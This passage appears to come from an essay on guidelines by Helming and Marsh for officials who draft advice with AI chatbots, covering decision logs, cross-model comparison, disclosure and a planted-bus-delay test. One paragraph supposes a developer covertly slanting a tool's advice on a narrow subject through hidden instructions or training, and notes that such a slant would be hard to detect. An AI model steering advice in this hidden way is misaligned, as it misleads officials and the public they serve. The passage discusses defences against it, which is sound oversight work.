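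A log helps only if somebody reads it, and Marsh asks whether documentation changes what officials do or merely creates paperwork. The guidelines try to address this by having the checker send back any draft that lacks a record of what the official accepted, changed and rejected. Teams are also supposed to compare samples of their work periodically, so that they would notice if five officials had received the same recommendation. Helming and Marsh tell them to treat such agreement as "shared influence" rather than consensus.

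For the same reason, a second model is most informative when it disagrees with the first. The official learns something specific if only one draft mentions the buses, but very little if neither does.

Disclosure is the weakest safeguard when it is only a label. Marsh asks what a reader is supposed to do with one, and the nudge experiments suggest that knowing about an influence often changes little. A fuller statement is more useful. According to the one on his own research, his co-author, Loi, used AI for research, argument and writing, while Marsh used it only at the end to look for omissions and had the final say on framing. Readers can then tell that the person who settled the framing had mostly worked without AI.

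None of these measures would reliably expose a developer who secretly steered advice on one narrow subject. A department would need a contract that let independent testers see the tool's hidden instructions, and even those instructions wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training. Using several suppliers would at least limit how many offices one company could influence.

This checking takes time, and officials use chatbots largely to save time. Helming and Marsh therefore exempt uses that can't affect the framing, such as copying figures into a table. A department could save more time by running the test with the planted bus delays once for each new version of a model. Individual officials would then only need to write their own list first, repeat the request for a different reader, and keep a short record of both.
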